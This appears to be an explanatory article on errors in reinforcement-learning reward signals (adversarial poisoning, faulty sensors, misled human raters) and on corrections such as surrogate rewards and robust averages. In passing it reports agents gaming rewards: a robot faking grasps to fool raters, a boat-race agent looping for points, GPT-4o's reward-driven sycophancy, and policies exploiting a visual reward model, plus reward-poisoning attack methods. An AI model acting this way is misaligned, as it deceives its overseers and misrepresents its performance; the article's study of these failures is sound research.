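# Reward noise from adversaries, sensors and human judges, and how to train agents under each

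## Where errors in a reward signal come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. At each step the agent is in some state (a camera image, a board position, a user's question), takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with later rewards counting less: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

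The reward in this loop can be wrong. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, place the computation of the reward in the agent's environment "because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily". But the environment includes cameras, web servers and people, and any of them can introduce errors. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, therefore distinguish the true reward, which the designer intends the agent to maximise, from the observed reward, which the agent receives and is trained on.

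### Tampering, faulty instruments and human judgement

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) names three sources of error: sensors that respond to temperature and lighting, human instructors who differ widely in their feedback, and adversaries. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) lists the same three. Both papers estimate the pattern of the errors and correct for it, whatever the source. The adversary that Wang and colleagues cite alters the frames of a video game, which changes what the agent sees but not the reward signal.

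Online advertising is a cleaner example of tampering. A platform chooses an ad for each page view and earns a reward if the user clicks. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a bot that repeatedly makes searches to trigger one particular ad and never clicks on it. The ad looks unpopular, so the platform shows a competitor's ad instead. Fraud of this general kind is not rare. *Clicktok* (Nagaraja and Shah, 2019) cites measurement studies in which a third of the clicks that ad networks supplied could be spam. Language models that learn from their users can also be tampered with. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single ordinary user's feedback can change what a model tells everyone.

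For instrument error, take the robot arms of *QT-Opt* (2018), which learned to pick objects out of a bin. An arm earned a reward of 1 for a successful grasp and 0 otherwise, and a camera test decided which. The camera took one picture of the bin after the grasp, with the arm out of view, and a second after the arm had tried to drop whatever it was holding. If the two pictures differed by enough, the grasp counted as a success. A small object changes few pixels, so the test can miss it. When the researchers went through 28 recorded failures of a policy that succeeded on 96% of its grasps, 3 turned out to be real successes. Errors on this scale evidently did not stop the policy from becoming very good. (A review of recorded failures cannot, of course, reveal how many real failures the camera passed as successes.)

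Human judges can also introduce errors when what they see is misleading. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one in each. A program fitted a reward function to those choices, and the agent trained on it. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The camera view misled the rater, who was neither hostile nor careless, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

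In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its widely used model GPT-4o that had been trained with an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company began to withdraw the update three days after release.

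### Two doors and ten wrong rewards

A toy example shows why the share of wrong rewards doesn't reliably predict the damage they do. An agent can open door A, which succeeds 60% of the time, or door B, which succeeds 50% of the time. It gets a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This randomness is not an error. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes a stochastic reward, which varies because the world does, from a corrupted reward, which doesn't match the true one. The agent tries each door 50 times, sees on average 30 successes at A and 25 at B, and from then on prefers the door that had more successes.

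Now let something alter about 10 of the 100 rewards.

Suppose a faulty sensor flips each reward with probability 0.1. Door A's expected success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and door B's stays at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. A still leads, but by 0.08 instead of 0.10. With a perfect sensor, B comes out ahead by luck in about 13% of such 100-trial experiments, and the flips raise this to about 18%. Running more trials shrinks both figures towards zero.

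An adversary who wants the agent to choose door B picks which rewards to corrupt rather than flipping them at random. If it erases 10 of door A's 30 successes in 50 tries, A's success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.40, below B's 0.50, and the agent chooses B.

A human rater can cause the same mistake without intending to. Suppose some of B's failures look like successes, as the robot's fake grasp did, and the rater counts 10 of B's 25 failures as successes. B then scores 35 out of 50, or 0.70, against A's accurate score of 0.60, so the agent chooses B again.

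### Five questions to ask of any error

What separates these cases is where the wrong rewards fall and what happens to them as training goes on.

Errors that occur independently at each observation, like the sensor's flips, average out, but errors that stay fixed do not. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and collected a high observed reward while losing every race. More laps would not have exposed the mistake. A wrong entry in an answer key is also fixed, since it repeats whenever its question comes up. Simulations tend to assume independent errors, which do less harm. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested robots that move on to a new command once a detector reports success, and found that missed successes did only moderate harm. It attributes this to the simulated misses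 being independent, so that a detector that failed at one check would probably work at the next. A real detector may keep missing the same success for a very long time, leaving the robot stuck on a task it has already finished.

A related matter is whether the error depends on the situation. The usual model of a sensor, which *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) adopts, has two fixed numbers: sensitivity, the probability that the sensor detects a thing that is there, and specificity, the probability that it stays silent when the thing is absent. Under that model nothing but the truth affects the chance of an error. In symbols, with $r$ for the true reward, $\tilde r$ for the observed one, $s$ for the state and $a$ for the action,

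$$P(\tilde r \mid r, s, a) = P(\tilde r \mid r).$$

Real sensors often introduce errors into the reward. The grasping system in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016) checked whether the gripper's fingers had closed completely, which works for large objects but can miss small or thin ones.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifiers, which are programs or models that automatically mark a language model's answers right or wrong. Its main distinction is between random and systematic errors. Given the true reward, a random error is independent of the question and the answer. A systematic error depends on something about the answer itself. For example, a verifier may reject correct results written in an unusual format or accept anything that contains a certain word. Training can teach a policy to trigger or avoid systematic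 errors, but not random ones. The direction of a systematic error therefore matters a lot. A test that misses small objects would steer training towards large ones, whereas a rater who credits hidden objects steers it towards hiding them. An exploitable error is one in the agent's favour that the agent can learn to trigger.

Some errors also depend on what the agent has learned so far. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compares two attackers who want to force a chosen policy on an agent. The non-adaptive attacker decides each change to the reward using only the current state, the action and the next state. The adaptive attacker also uses the agent's learning progress. Under mild conditions, the adaptive attacker can succeed in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, while the non-adaptive one needs exponentially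 many. People who mean no harm also react to the learner. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports that an agent's current policy influences the numerical feedback people give it.

Errors can become more common as the policy changes, even if the rule that produces them stays the same. The rater at the two doors makes 10 mistakes in 50 trials at B and none at A, so 10% of rewards are wrong while the agent divides its time equally. Once the agent always chooses B, 20% are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers' errors shift this way as the policy improves, so an error rate measured before training can be out of date by the end.

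The limit on the error can be a total or a rate. Lykouris and colleagues give the adversary a corruption budget $C$, which caps the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any option's reward in each round. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) uses the same kind of budget for false clicks on ranked lists. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) instead lets the attacker corrupt a fixed fraction of timesteps. In 100 trials at the doors, the two limits can be identical, since a total of 10 erasures is also 10% of the rewards. In 5,000 trials, 2,500 at each door, an adversary limited to 10 erasures can only lower A's observed success rate from 0.600 to 0.596. An adversary who may alter 10% of all rewards can erase 500 of A's successes and keep the rate at 0.40 however long the trials continue.

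Finally, a reward signal may have no single true reward behind it. Whether a robot is holding an object is a matter of fact, but there may be no fact about which of two answers to a vague request is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classified the disagreements in datasets of human preferences and traced most of them to factors such as underspecified tasks and response style, which undercuts the common assumption that disagreement is simple noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for unwanted variation that hides a true label, and treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as information to keep. When disagreement is of this second kind, a method that "corrects" the minority's labels favors the majority's view rather than recovering a true label.

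The table gives the answers that usually hold for each source. They are tendencies, and the bottom row has an exception to each.

| Question | Tampering | Instrument error | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh each time, or fixed? | As the adversary chooses | Afresh, in the usual sensor model | Partly fixed: a rater's habits recur |
| Does it depend on the situation? | Yes, on the adversary's target | Not in the usual model; somewhat in practice | Yes, on how things look |
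| Does it react to the learner? | Often | No | Often |
| Does a rate or a total limit it? | Usually a total | A rate | A rate |
| Is there one true reward? | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Exception | An attacker who ignores the agent's learning | A learned visual reward that the policy exploits | A lapse of attention |

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the exception for instruments in *CriticHack*. They trained robot policies in simulation on scores from a visual reward model, a neural network that rates a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. The instruction was to open the middle drawer. Opening a different drawer looks like progress, and the model scored it well above most other failures. On a physical robot, failures of this sort rose from 8.3% of trials before the training to 24.2% after it. Success also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so tracking success alone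 would have hidden the problem. The reward model is an instrument, but its errors behave like those of the rater who fell for the fake grasp. Conversely, a tired rater who presses the wrong button makes the kind of error expected from a cheap sensor.

### Source or structure?

If source and structure match this loosely, perhaps the analysis can ignore the source. Everitt and colleagues come close to doing this. They treat the boat race, a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, and an agent that hijacks its own reward channel as instances of one problem, which is to optimise the true reward despite possibly corrupt data. Lykouris and colleagues likewise apply their adversary model to a restaurant whose ratings dip because of construction next door. Nobody is attacking the restaurant, but the bad data come in a burst of limited size, and a guarantee that holds for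 the worst such burst also holds for an accidental one.

However, a designer seldom knows the answers to the five questions in advance and often does know where the reward comes from. According to *RLNVR* (2025), most methods assume either noise that averages to zero or an adversary within known bounds, while real-world feedback tends to have systematic biases, change over time and follow no known distribution. When so little is known about the errors, their source may be the best clue available. The five questions may also be too coarse, since in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) how often a systematic error occurred determined whether the model exploited it. The source also matters for repairs outside training, such as blocking a bot, replacing a camera, or drawing white lines on a scene for a rater.

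For training, the source of an error is only a clue to the error's structure, unless someone can show two errors that have the same answers to all five questions, come from different sources, and still call for different training. Intent looks like the best candidate for something that matters in itself, because an adversary, unlike a dirty lens, can change tactics when the designer changes methods. But the question of whether the error reacts already covers that difference.

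## Theory of random errors and how to undo them

Suppose a sensor adds an error $\eta_t$ to every reward, so that the agent observes $\tilde r_t = r_t + \eta_t$. If the errors average zero in every situation, each policy's expected return is what a perfect sensor would have given:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \tilde r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \eta_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

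So the best policy stays the best, and the noise only slows learning. To tell apart two options whose average rewards differ by $\Delta$, an agent needs a number of trials roughly proportional to $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single observed reward. The true rewards at the two doors have a variance of about 0.25. Adding zero-mean noise with the same variance doubles $\sigma^2$, which roughly doubles the number of trials needed.

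The error must average zero in every situation, because an error that averages −0.1 at door A and +0.1 at door B averages zero overall but still makes B look better than A.

### Averaging the noise away

Many agents learn a value function $V(s)$, an estimate of the expected return from state $s$. After each step, they move $V(s_t)$ towards a target, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. If the observed reward is off by 3, the target is too, and later updates pass part of the error back to earlier states.

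The remedy in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* is to train a second predictor, which estimates the average reward in each situation, and to put its estimate into the target instead of the raw reading. In the simplest case the estimate is the mean of $N$ past rewards for the same state, action and next state. The variance of the target then changes by

$$-\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\Big(\operatorname{var}(r_t) + 2\operatorname{cov}\big(r_t, \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big).$$

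This reduces the variance unless the reward and the value of the next state are strongly negatively correlated. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the covariance is zero, and ten past readings remove 90% of the variance that the reward contributes. But the predictor needs the right inputs. For example, some simulated robots are penalized for using a lot of torque, and a predictor given the state but not the action will struggle to learn that penalty. In the paper's tests on simulated robots, the method helped at every level of zero-mean noise and did slightly worse than standard training without noise.

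Averaging cannot remove a bias, though, and a sensor that reports only 0 or 1 can't make zero-mean errors, because an error can only lower a true reward of 1 or raise a true reward of 0. If the sensor flips 10% of its readings, a reward predictor at door A converges to 0.58 instead of the true mean of 0.60.

### Flips and the surrogate reward

Wang and colleagues describe such errors with a confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $c_{jk}$ is the probability that a true reward $R_j$ appears as $R_k$. Rewards of 0 and 1 need only two numbers: $e_+$, the probability that a true 1 appears as 0 (a false negative), and $e_-$, the probability that a true 0 appears as 1 (a false positive). With the true reward in the rows, 0 first,

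$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1-e_- & e_- \\ e_+ & 1-e_+ \end{pmatrix}.$$

The agent can't tell which of its readings are wrong. But if it knows $C$, it can replace each reading with a number that is right on average, called the surrogate reward. Let $x_1$ be the number it uses when it observes a 1, and $x_0$ the number it uses when it observes a 0. Averaged over the sensor's errors, these have to equal the true reward in both cases:

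$$(1-e_+)\,x_1 + e_+\,x_0 = 1, \qquad e_-\,x_1 + (1-e_-)\,x_0 = 0.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $(1-e_+-e_-)(x_1-x_0)=1$, and so

$$x_1 = \frac{1-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}, \qquad x_0 = \frac{-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}.$$

When 1s and 0s each flip 10% of the time, the correction replaces an observed 1 with 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and an observed 0 with −0.1/0.8 = −0.125. A true 1 then averages 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and a true 0 averages 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. The correction restores door A's success rate from the observed 0.58 to 0.60.

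With more than two reward levels, the same conditions become $R = C\hat R$, where $R$ lists the true values and $\hat R$ the surrogates. If $C$ has an inverse, the solution is $\hat R = C^{-1}R$. The idea comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels* by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, who used it to train classifiers on examples with randomly flipped labels. For a continuous reward, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each as one level. Narrower intervals lose less detail but require estimating a bigger matrix. Chen and colleagues instead model an error as shifting the reward by a whole number of intervals, which keeps the observed reward continuous.

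In the two-door example, using the surrogate reward doesn't change the agent's choice. The surrogate is a stretched and shifted copy of the observed reward, so if both doors are tried equally often, the door with the higher observed average also has the higher surrogate average. The agent will still pick the wrong door in 18% of experiments.

The correction matters when the errors distort the rewards unevenly. Suppose a robot loads 0, 1 or 2 kg of parts onto a scale and receives the scale's reading as its reward. A 2 kg load overloads the scale, which then reads 0 in 60% of cases. The average reward is therefore 0.8 for a 2 kg load and 1 for a 1 kg load, so an uncorrected robot learns to load 1 kg instead of 2. Inverting the matrix turns an observed 2 into a 5, which raises the average reward for a 2 kg load to 0.4 × 5 = 2, its true weight.

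The shift in average reward also matters when the agent controls how long an episode lasts. In CartPole, a standard test, the agent earns +1 for every step that it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, up to 200 steps. Wang and colleagues changed some of these rewards to −1. If 70% change, each step earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and the best plan is to drop the pole as fast as possible. At this noise level, four of the five algorithms trained on uncorrected rewards averaged under 20 steps. If every episode had the same length, the shift would have lowered every policy's return by the same amount and done no harm. The surrogate reward turns an observed +1 into about 5.67 and leaves −1 alone, which brings the average back to +1.

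### What a flip costs

The formulas for $x_1$ and $x_0$ both divide by $1-e_+-e_-$, which is the determinant of the two-by-two matrix $C$. It has a simple meaning in bandit problems, where, as at the two doors, an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options and nothing else changes. Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, write the observed success rate as a straight line in the true success rate $p$:

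$$\tilde p = e_- + (1-e_+-e_-)\,p.$$

The factor is the slope of that line. A 10% flip rate shrinks the gap between the doors from 0.10 to 0.08. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the agent needs about $1/0.8^2 \approx 1.6$ times as many. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of this form for a version of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. With surrogate rewards, the number of samples it needs grows by a factor of at most order $1/\det(C)^2$.

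| Flips in both directions | Factor | Surrogate for an observed 1 | Surrogate for an observed 0 | Samples needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 6.25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | none | none | no number is enough |
| 90% | −0.8 | −0.125 | 1.125 | 1.6 |

This is an upper bound, but in bandit problems even a cleverer method can't do much better. Gajane and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret (the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy) for any algorithm that does reasonably well on every such problem. For the two doors, their formula gives a long-run regret of at least $4.9 \ln T$ after $T$ tries with a perfect sensor, and $7.7 \ln T$ with 10% flips. The ratio is again about 1.6, and at 30% flips it is 6.4. The flips destroy information that the surrogate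 reward can't recover. With 10% flips, an agent needs about 79 tries at each door to choose as reliably as it would after 50 with a perfect sensor.

When the factor is zero, the observed reward carries no information about the true one. This happens when half of all rewards are flipped at random. It also happens when a sensor misses 70% of successes and reports 30% of failures as successes, because it then reports success 30% of the time whatever the true outcome.

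When the factor is below zero, an uncorrected agent prefers the worse door. At 90% flips, door A looks like 0.42 and door B like 0.50. But an agent that knows the rates loses no more than it would at 10% flips, because a sensor that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time. The surrogate values swap places. (Natarajan and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the two error rates sum to less than 1.) *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds that when language models are trained on faulty marks, the sign of the same factor determines whether the model improves, drifts or gets worse. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies a similar correction.

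### Finding the error rates

Sometimes the agent's designer knows $C$ because somebody chose it. Gajane and colleagues study recommender systems whose users randomly falsify their feedback before sending it, so that the platform never knows for certain what any one user liked. A standard measure of privacy, $\epsilon$, determines the flip rate and therefore the slope, which is $(e^\epsilon-1)/(e^\epsilon+1)$. At $\epsilon = 1$, users flip about 27% of their answers and the slope is 0.46, so the platform needs nearly five times as much feedback as it would with truthful answers.

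Real sensors don't come with such a specification, so Wang and colleagues estimate the matrix by majority vote. The agent collects repeated readings for each combination of state and action, takes the most common reading as the true reward, and counts how often the others appeared. If one lever gave 90 ones and 10 zeros, and another gave 88 zeros and 12 ones, the agent concludes that the true reward is always 1 for the first and always 0 for the second, so it estimates $e_+ = 0.10$ and $e_- = 0.12$. The agent discards old readings so that its estimates can follow changes in the sensor's error rates.

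The method requires the agent to see the same situation many times. Games played from screen images almost never repeat a situation exactly, so Wang and colleagues treat neighbouring frames as the same state. Chen and colleagues solve the problem more neatly by training a neural network to predict the whole distribution of observed rewards from the state, action and next state, which lets data from one situation improve predictions for similar ones. They take the most likely reward interval as the true one.

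Both methods assume that the most frequent reading is correct. That assumption fails for the overloaded scale, where both would record a 2 kg load as an empty scale.

They also assume that the true reward in a given situation is always the same. Door A breaks this assumption because its true reward varies by chance. Suppose 100 tries at A give 58 ones and 100 tries at B give 49. By majority vote, the agent labels every try at A a success and every try at B a failure. It then mistakes ordinary luck for sensor error, estimating that the sensor misses 42% of successes and reports 49% of failures as successes. The factor is then 0.09 instead of 0.8. Each observed 1 becomes about 5.7 and each observed 0 about −5.4, so the corrected averages are 1 for A and 0 for B.

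When rewards are random, no way of counting the readings can separate the sensor's errors from the randomness of the rewards, a limit that Wang and colleagues acknowledge by restricting their estimator to deterministic rewards. A sensor will report success 58% of the time if it is perfect and the door succeeds 58% of the time, if it flips 10% of readings and the door succeeds 60% of the time, or if it flips 90% of readings and the door succeeds 40% of the time. In the last case, door B, at 50%, is the better choice. Telling these cases apart requires other information, such as a batch of outcomes that someone has checked by hand.

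### Rare, enormous errors

Some zero-mean noise averages out very slowly because it includes a few huge errors. Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give network routing times, localisation errors and noise in images and audio as real examples. A number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the privacy measure) describes the tail, and the average of $|\tilde r|^{1+\epsilon}$ must be finite. The variance is finite when $\epsilon = 1$ but may be infinite when $\epsilon$ is smaller.

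A plain average does badly here because one extreme reading can shift it by any amount. Suppose nine readings of a reward whose true value is 1 are: 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.0, 1.1, 100 and 0.9. Their average is 12. The median-of-means method splits them into three blocks of three, averages each block to get 1, 1 and 34, and takes the median, which is 1. The median of the raw readings is also 1, but it estimates the median reward, which can differ from the mean when rewards are skewed. For example, it would put door A at 1 because most tries there succeed.

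Median-of-means works because one extreme reading can distort only one block. With blocks of a suitable size, each has at most a one-in-four chance of being far off, and the median is far off only if at least half the blocks are. The chance of that shrinks exponentially as the number of blocks grows. If the variance is finite, raising the confidence level from 99% to 99.99% makes the guaranteed margin of error 10 times as wide for a plain average, but only about 1.4 times as wide for median-of-means.

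Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012) applied robust averages to bandit problems in *Bandits with heavy tail*. They showed that if the variance is finite, each inferior option adds regret of order at most $\log T/\Delta$, as with bounded rewards, where $\Delta$ is the gap between its mean reward and the best option's. If the variance is infinite but the moment of order $1+\epsilon$ is finite, the order becomes $\log T/\Delta^{1/\epsilon}$, and they proved that no algorithm can avoid this. For a gap of 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the multiplier on $\log T$ rises from about 10 to about 100.

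Zhuang and Sui extend the result to problems with many states. They start from UCRL2, an algorithm that acts on the most optimistic picture of the world its data still allow. With plain averages and honest error margins, the margins become so wide that the agent ends up exploring at random. With robust averages, its regret over $T$ steps is at most of the order of

$$DS\sqrt{AT} + (SAT)^{1/(1+\epsilon)},$$

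ignoring logarithms, where $S$ and $A$ count the states and actions and $D$ measures how long it takes to get from one state to another. The first term is the cost of learning how the world responds to actions, and the second is the cost of learning the rewards. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the second grows as $T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 after a million steps, while $\sqrt T$ is 1,000. Usually the rewards are the easy part to learn, but heavy tails reverse this. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on the growth with $T$. One practical drawback is that Zhuang and Sui's algorithms need to know $\epsilon$ in advance.

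Their version of Q-learning uses a simpler robust average, which sets any reading above a threshold to zero. The threshold rises as readings accumulate, so the bias it introduces fades. The fixed clipping common in deep reinforcement learning introduces a bias that doesn't fade, so it can make harmless noise harmful. For example, a true reward of 0.9 with equally likely errors of +0.3 and −0.3 averages 0.9, but if the agent clips readings above 1 down to 1, the average falls to 0.8. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) extends the theory to agents that generalise across states. Median-of-means fails when the noise is so extreme that it has no mean, so *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) uses a mean of medians instead.

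A robust average still converges to the mean of the rewards the sensor reports. If the sensor flips 10% of the rewards, median-of-means estimates door A's mean reward as 0.58, as any other average would.

### The adversary who flips coins

Wang and colleagues suggest that their model isn't very restrictive even if the noise is adversarial, since an adversary might, for example, reverse the reward. They are right about that adversary. If it reverses every reward, the factor is −1, and an agent that knows this can undo the damage completely without extra samples. Majority vote wouldn't reveal the reversal, because every reading is wrong in the same way. An adversary who flips each reward with a fixed probability is no different from a cheap sensor, and the same correction works.

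The correction can fail when an adversary chooses when to flip rewards. The adversary described earlier erased 10 of door A's 30 successes, leaving A with 20 out of 50 and B with 25 out of 50. Suppose the agent knows the exact error rates. Of the 55 true successes, 10 became failures, so $e_+ = 10/55$ and $e_- = 0$, and the correction turns an observed 1 into 1.22. Door A's corrected average is 0.49 and door B's is 0.61. The agent still chooses B, and by a wider margin than before, because the correction multiplies both averages by the same number.

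A separate matrix for each door would solve the problem. With $e_+ = 1/3$ at A and 0 at B, the averages return to 0.60 and 0.50, and the theory of Gajane and colleagues allows for such differences between options. But the theory assumes the rates are known, and an adversary has no reason to reveal them or keep them fixed. Wang and colleagues tested their estimator on error rates that changed during training, but the changes followed a schedule and didn't depend on what the agent did. Under the No Free Lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues, any agent can be misled if nothing limits the corruption. Wang and colleagues point out that their results don't contradict this theorem, because their model limits the corruption to random errors. That limit also excludes an adversary who chooses when to corrupt the reward.

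The correction can also fail without an adversary. A dirty lens that hid a third of door A's successes and none of door B's would, on average, produce the same 20 out of 50.

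## Theory of errors tied to particular situations

The theory of Everitt and colleagues covers errors that depend on location, such as those from a lens that is dirty at door A and clean at door B. In one of their examples, a household robot's short-circuited sensor reports the maximum reward whenever the robot stands in the shower.

### The robot in the shower

In an ordinary decision process, each state $s$ has a true reward $R(s)$, here between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function $f_s$ for each state, which turns the true reward into the observed one:

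$$\tilde R(s) = f_s(R(s)).$$

The function $f_s$ turns every reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in the kitchen. Adding such a function to a Markov decision process gives a corrupt reward Markov decision process.

Unlike a confusion matrix, $f_s$ differs from state to state, and within a state it always gives the same output for the same true reward. Even if showering is worth 0, the robot reads a reward of 1 on every visit, so averaging its readings doesn't help.

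Maximising observed reward can make a rare sensor error constant. Suppose a house has 1,000 states. In 999 of them the sensor works, and the true rewards are 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999. The last state is the shower, where the true reward is 0 but the sensor reads 1. While the robot visits all states equally often, only 0.1% of its observed rewards are wrong. Once it learns which state has the highest observed reward, it stays in the shower permanently, where every reading is wrong and it loses 0.999 per step compared with the best state. If 0.1% of 0-or-1 rewards were flipped at random instead, the gap between any two options' average rewards would shrink by only 0.2%.

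If a sensor were stuck at 0 in the robot's best state, the robot would lose only 0.001 reward per step in this house, because it would stay in the second-best state instead.

### The mirror-image world

Could a cleverer agent work out that the shower reading is false? Under the No Free Lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues, no agent can do so reliably unless something limits the corruption. The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image, in which the true reward is $R^-(s) = 1 - R(s)$ and the corruption function is $f^-_s(x) = f_s(1-x)$. The two reversals cancel:

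$$f^-_s(R^-(s)) = f_s\big(1-(1-R(s))\big) = f_s(R(s)).$$

The agent therefore observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both worlds. But its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so it can only do better in one by doing worse in the other.

Suppose the robot can either shower or bake cakes:

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward | True reward in the mirror image |
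|---|---|---|---|
| Showering | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A robot that always showers loses 0.8 per step in the original world, and one that always bakes loses 0.8 per step in the mirror image. A robot that tosses a coin at each step to choose between them loses 0.4 in both worlds, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss. The general proof uses the world with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. Any policy's regrets in that world and in its mirror image add up to the gap, so the larger of the two is at least half the gap. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

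In the mirror image, though, the baking sensor has to report a reward of 0.2 as 0.8, and every state that was honest in the original world becomes corrupt unless its reward is exactly one half. Assuming that most states are honest rules such worlds out.

### Knowing that a few states are corrupt

Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most $q$ states are corrupt. To make the rest of the problem easy, they also assume that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common: at least half of the states that might be corrupt are truly worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more, and so on. They also consider an agent that treats each observed reward only as evidence about the true one, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected true reward.

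This agent can still have a regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 1,000 such states, the regret can be 0.999 per step, almost the worst possible.

After exploring, the agent has one reading for each state, and further visits add no information. Suppose it settles in the state that reads 1. Its readings are consistent with a world in which every sensor works, but also with one in which that state is really worth $1/n$ and the state that reads $1/n$ is really worth 1. Only two states are corrupt in this second world. The agent knows that two may be corrupt but not which two, so it behaves the same way in both worlds, and in the second it earns $1/n$ when it could have earned 1.

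Distrusting high readings wouldn't protect the agent. If it avoids 1s, it will prefer some other reading, perhaps 0.9, and the same swap can happen there. The proof excludes a few priors that leave the agent with no preferred reading. This is a worst-case result, and an agent whose prior beliefs happened to describe the corruption accurately could do well on average, but it would have no way to check those beliefs.

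### Asking from another room

The robot learns the reward for showering only while it is in the shower, so nothing contradicts the false reading. Decoupled feedback removes that restriction because the report an agent receives in one state can be about another. For example, the robot could stand in the kitchen and ask a person whether showering is useful.

Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, each worth 0 or 1, of which at most one is corrupt. Under decoupled feedback, the agent observes in both states that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. Both values must be true, because a false one would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary agent observes the same values, but sees each state's reward only in that state. The true rewards could then be 0 and 1, 0 and 0 if state 2 is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if state 1 is corrupt. The agent can rule out only 1 and 0.

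In general, the agent can learn every true reward if, for each state, at least one of two conditions holds:

- the agent can observe its reward from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory where engineers built the robot;
- the agent can observe its reward from more than $2q$ states.

With $2q+1$ observers, at most $q$ are wrong and at least $q+1$ agree on the truth, so a majority vote identifies it. The two-state example has only two observers, though the rule requires three. It works because the two happen to agree. If they disagreed, the agent couldn't tell which one was faulty.

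Unlike the majority vote of Wang and colleagues, this one can expose a fixed error, because the votes come from different places.

The theorem guarantees that the agent will eventually learn the true rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that this will happen soon. In the proof, the agent explores at random until it has received reward information about every state from every other state. For a five-by-five grid with five possible moves, the bound on the time this takes is about $8 \times 10^{16}$ steps, though a sensible agent would explore far faster.

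Reports from other states also have to be independent of the faulty state. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that infers what a person wants from the person's actions. In one state, a fault makes the agent misread the person's action as a choice to stay there. The person's actions in the other state don't show which state is better, so the agent stays in the faulty state permanently.

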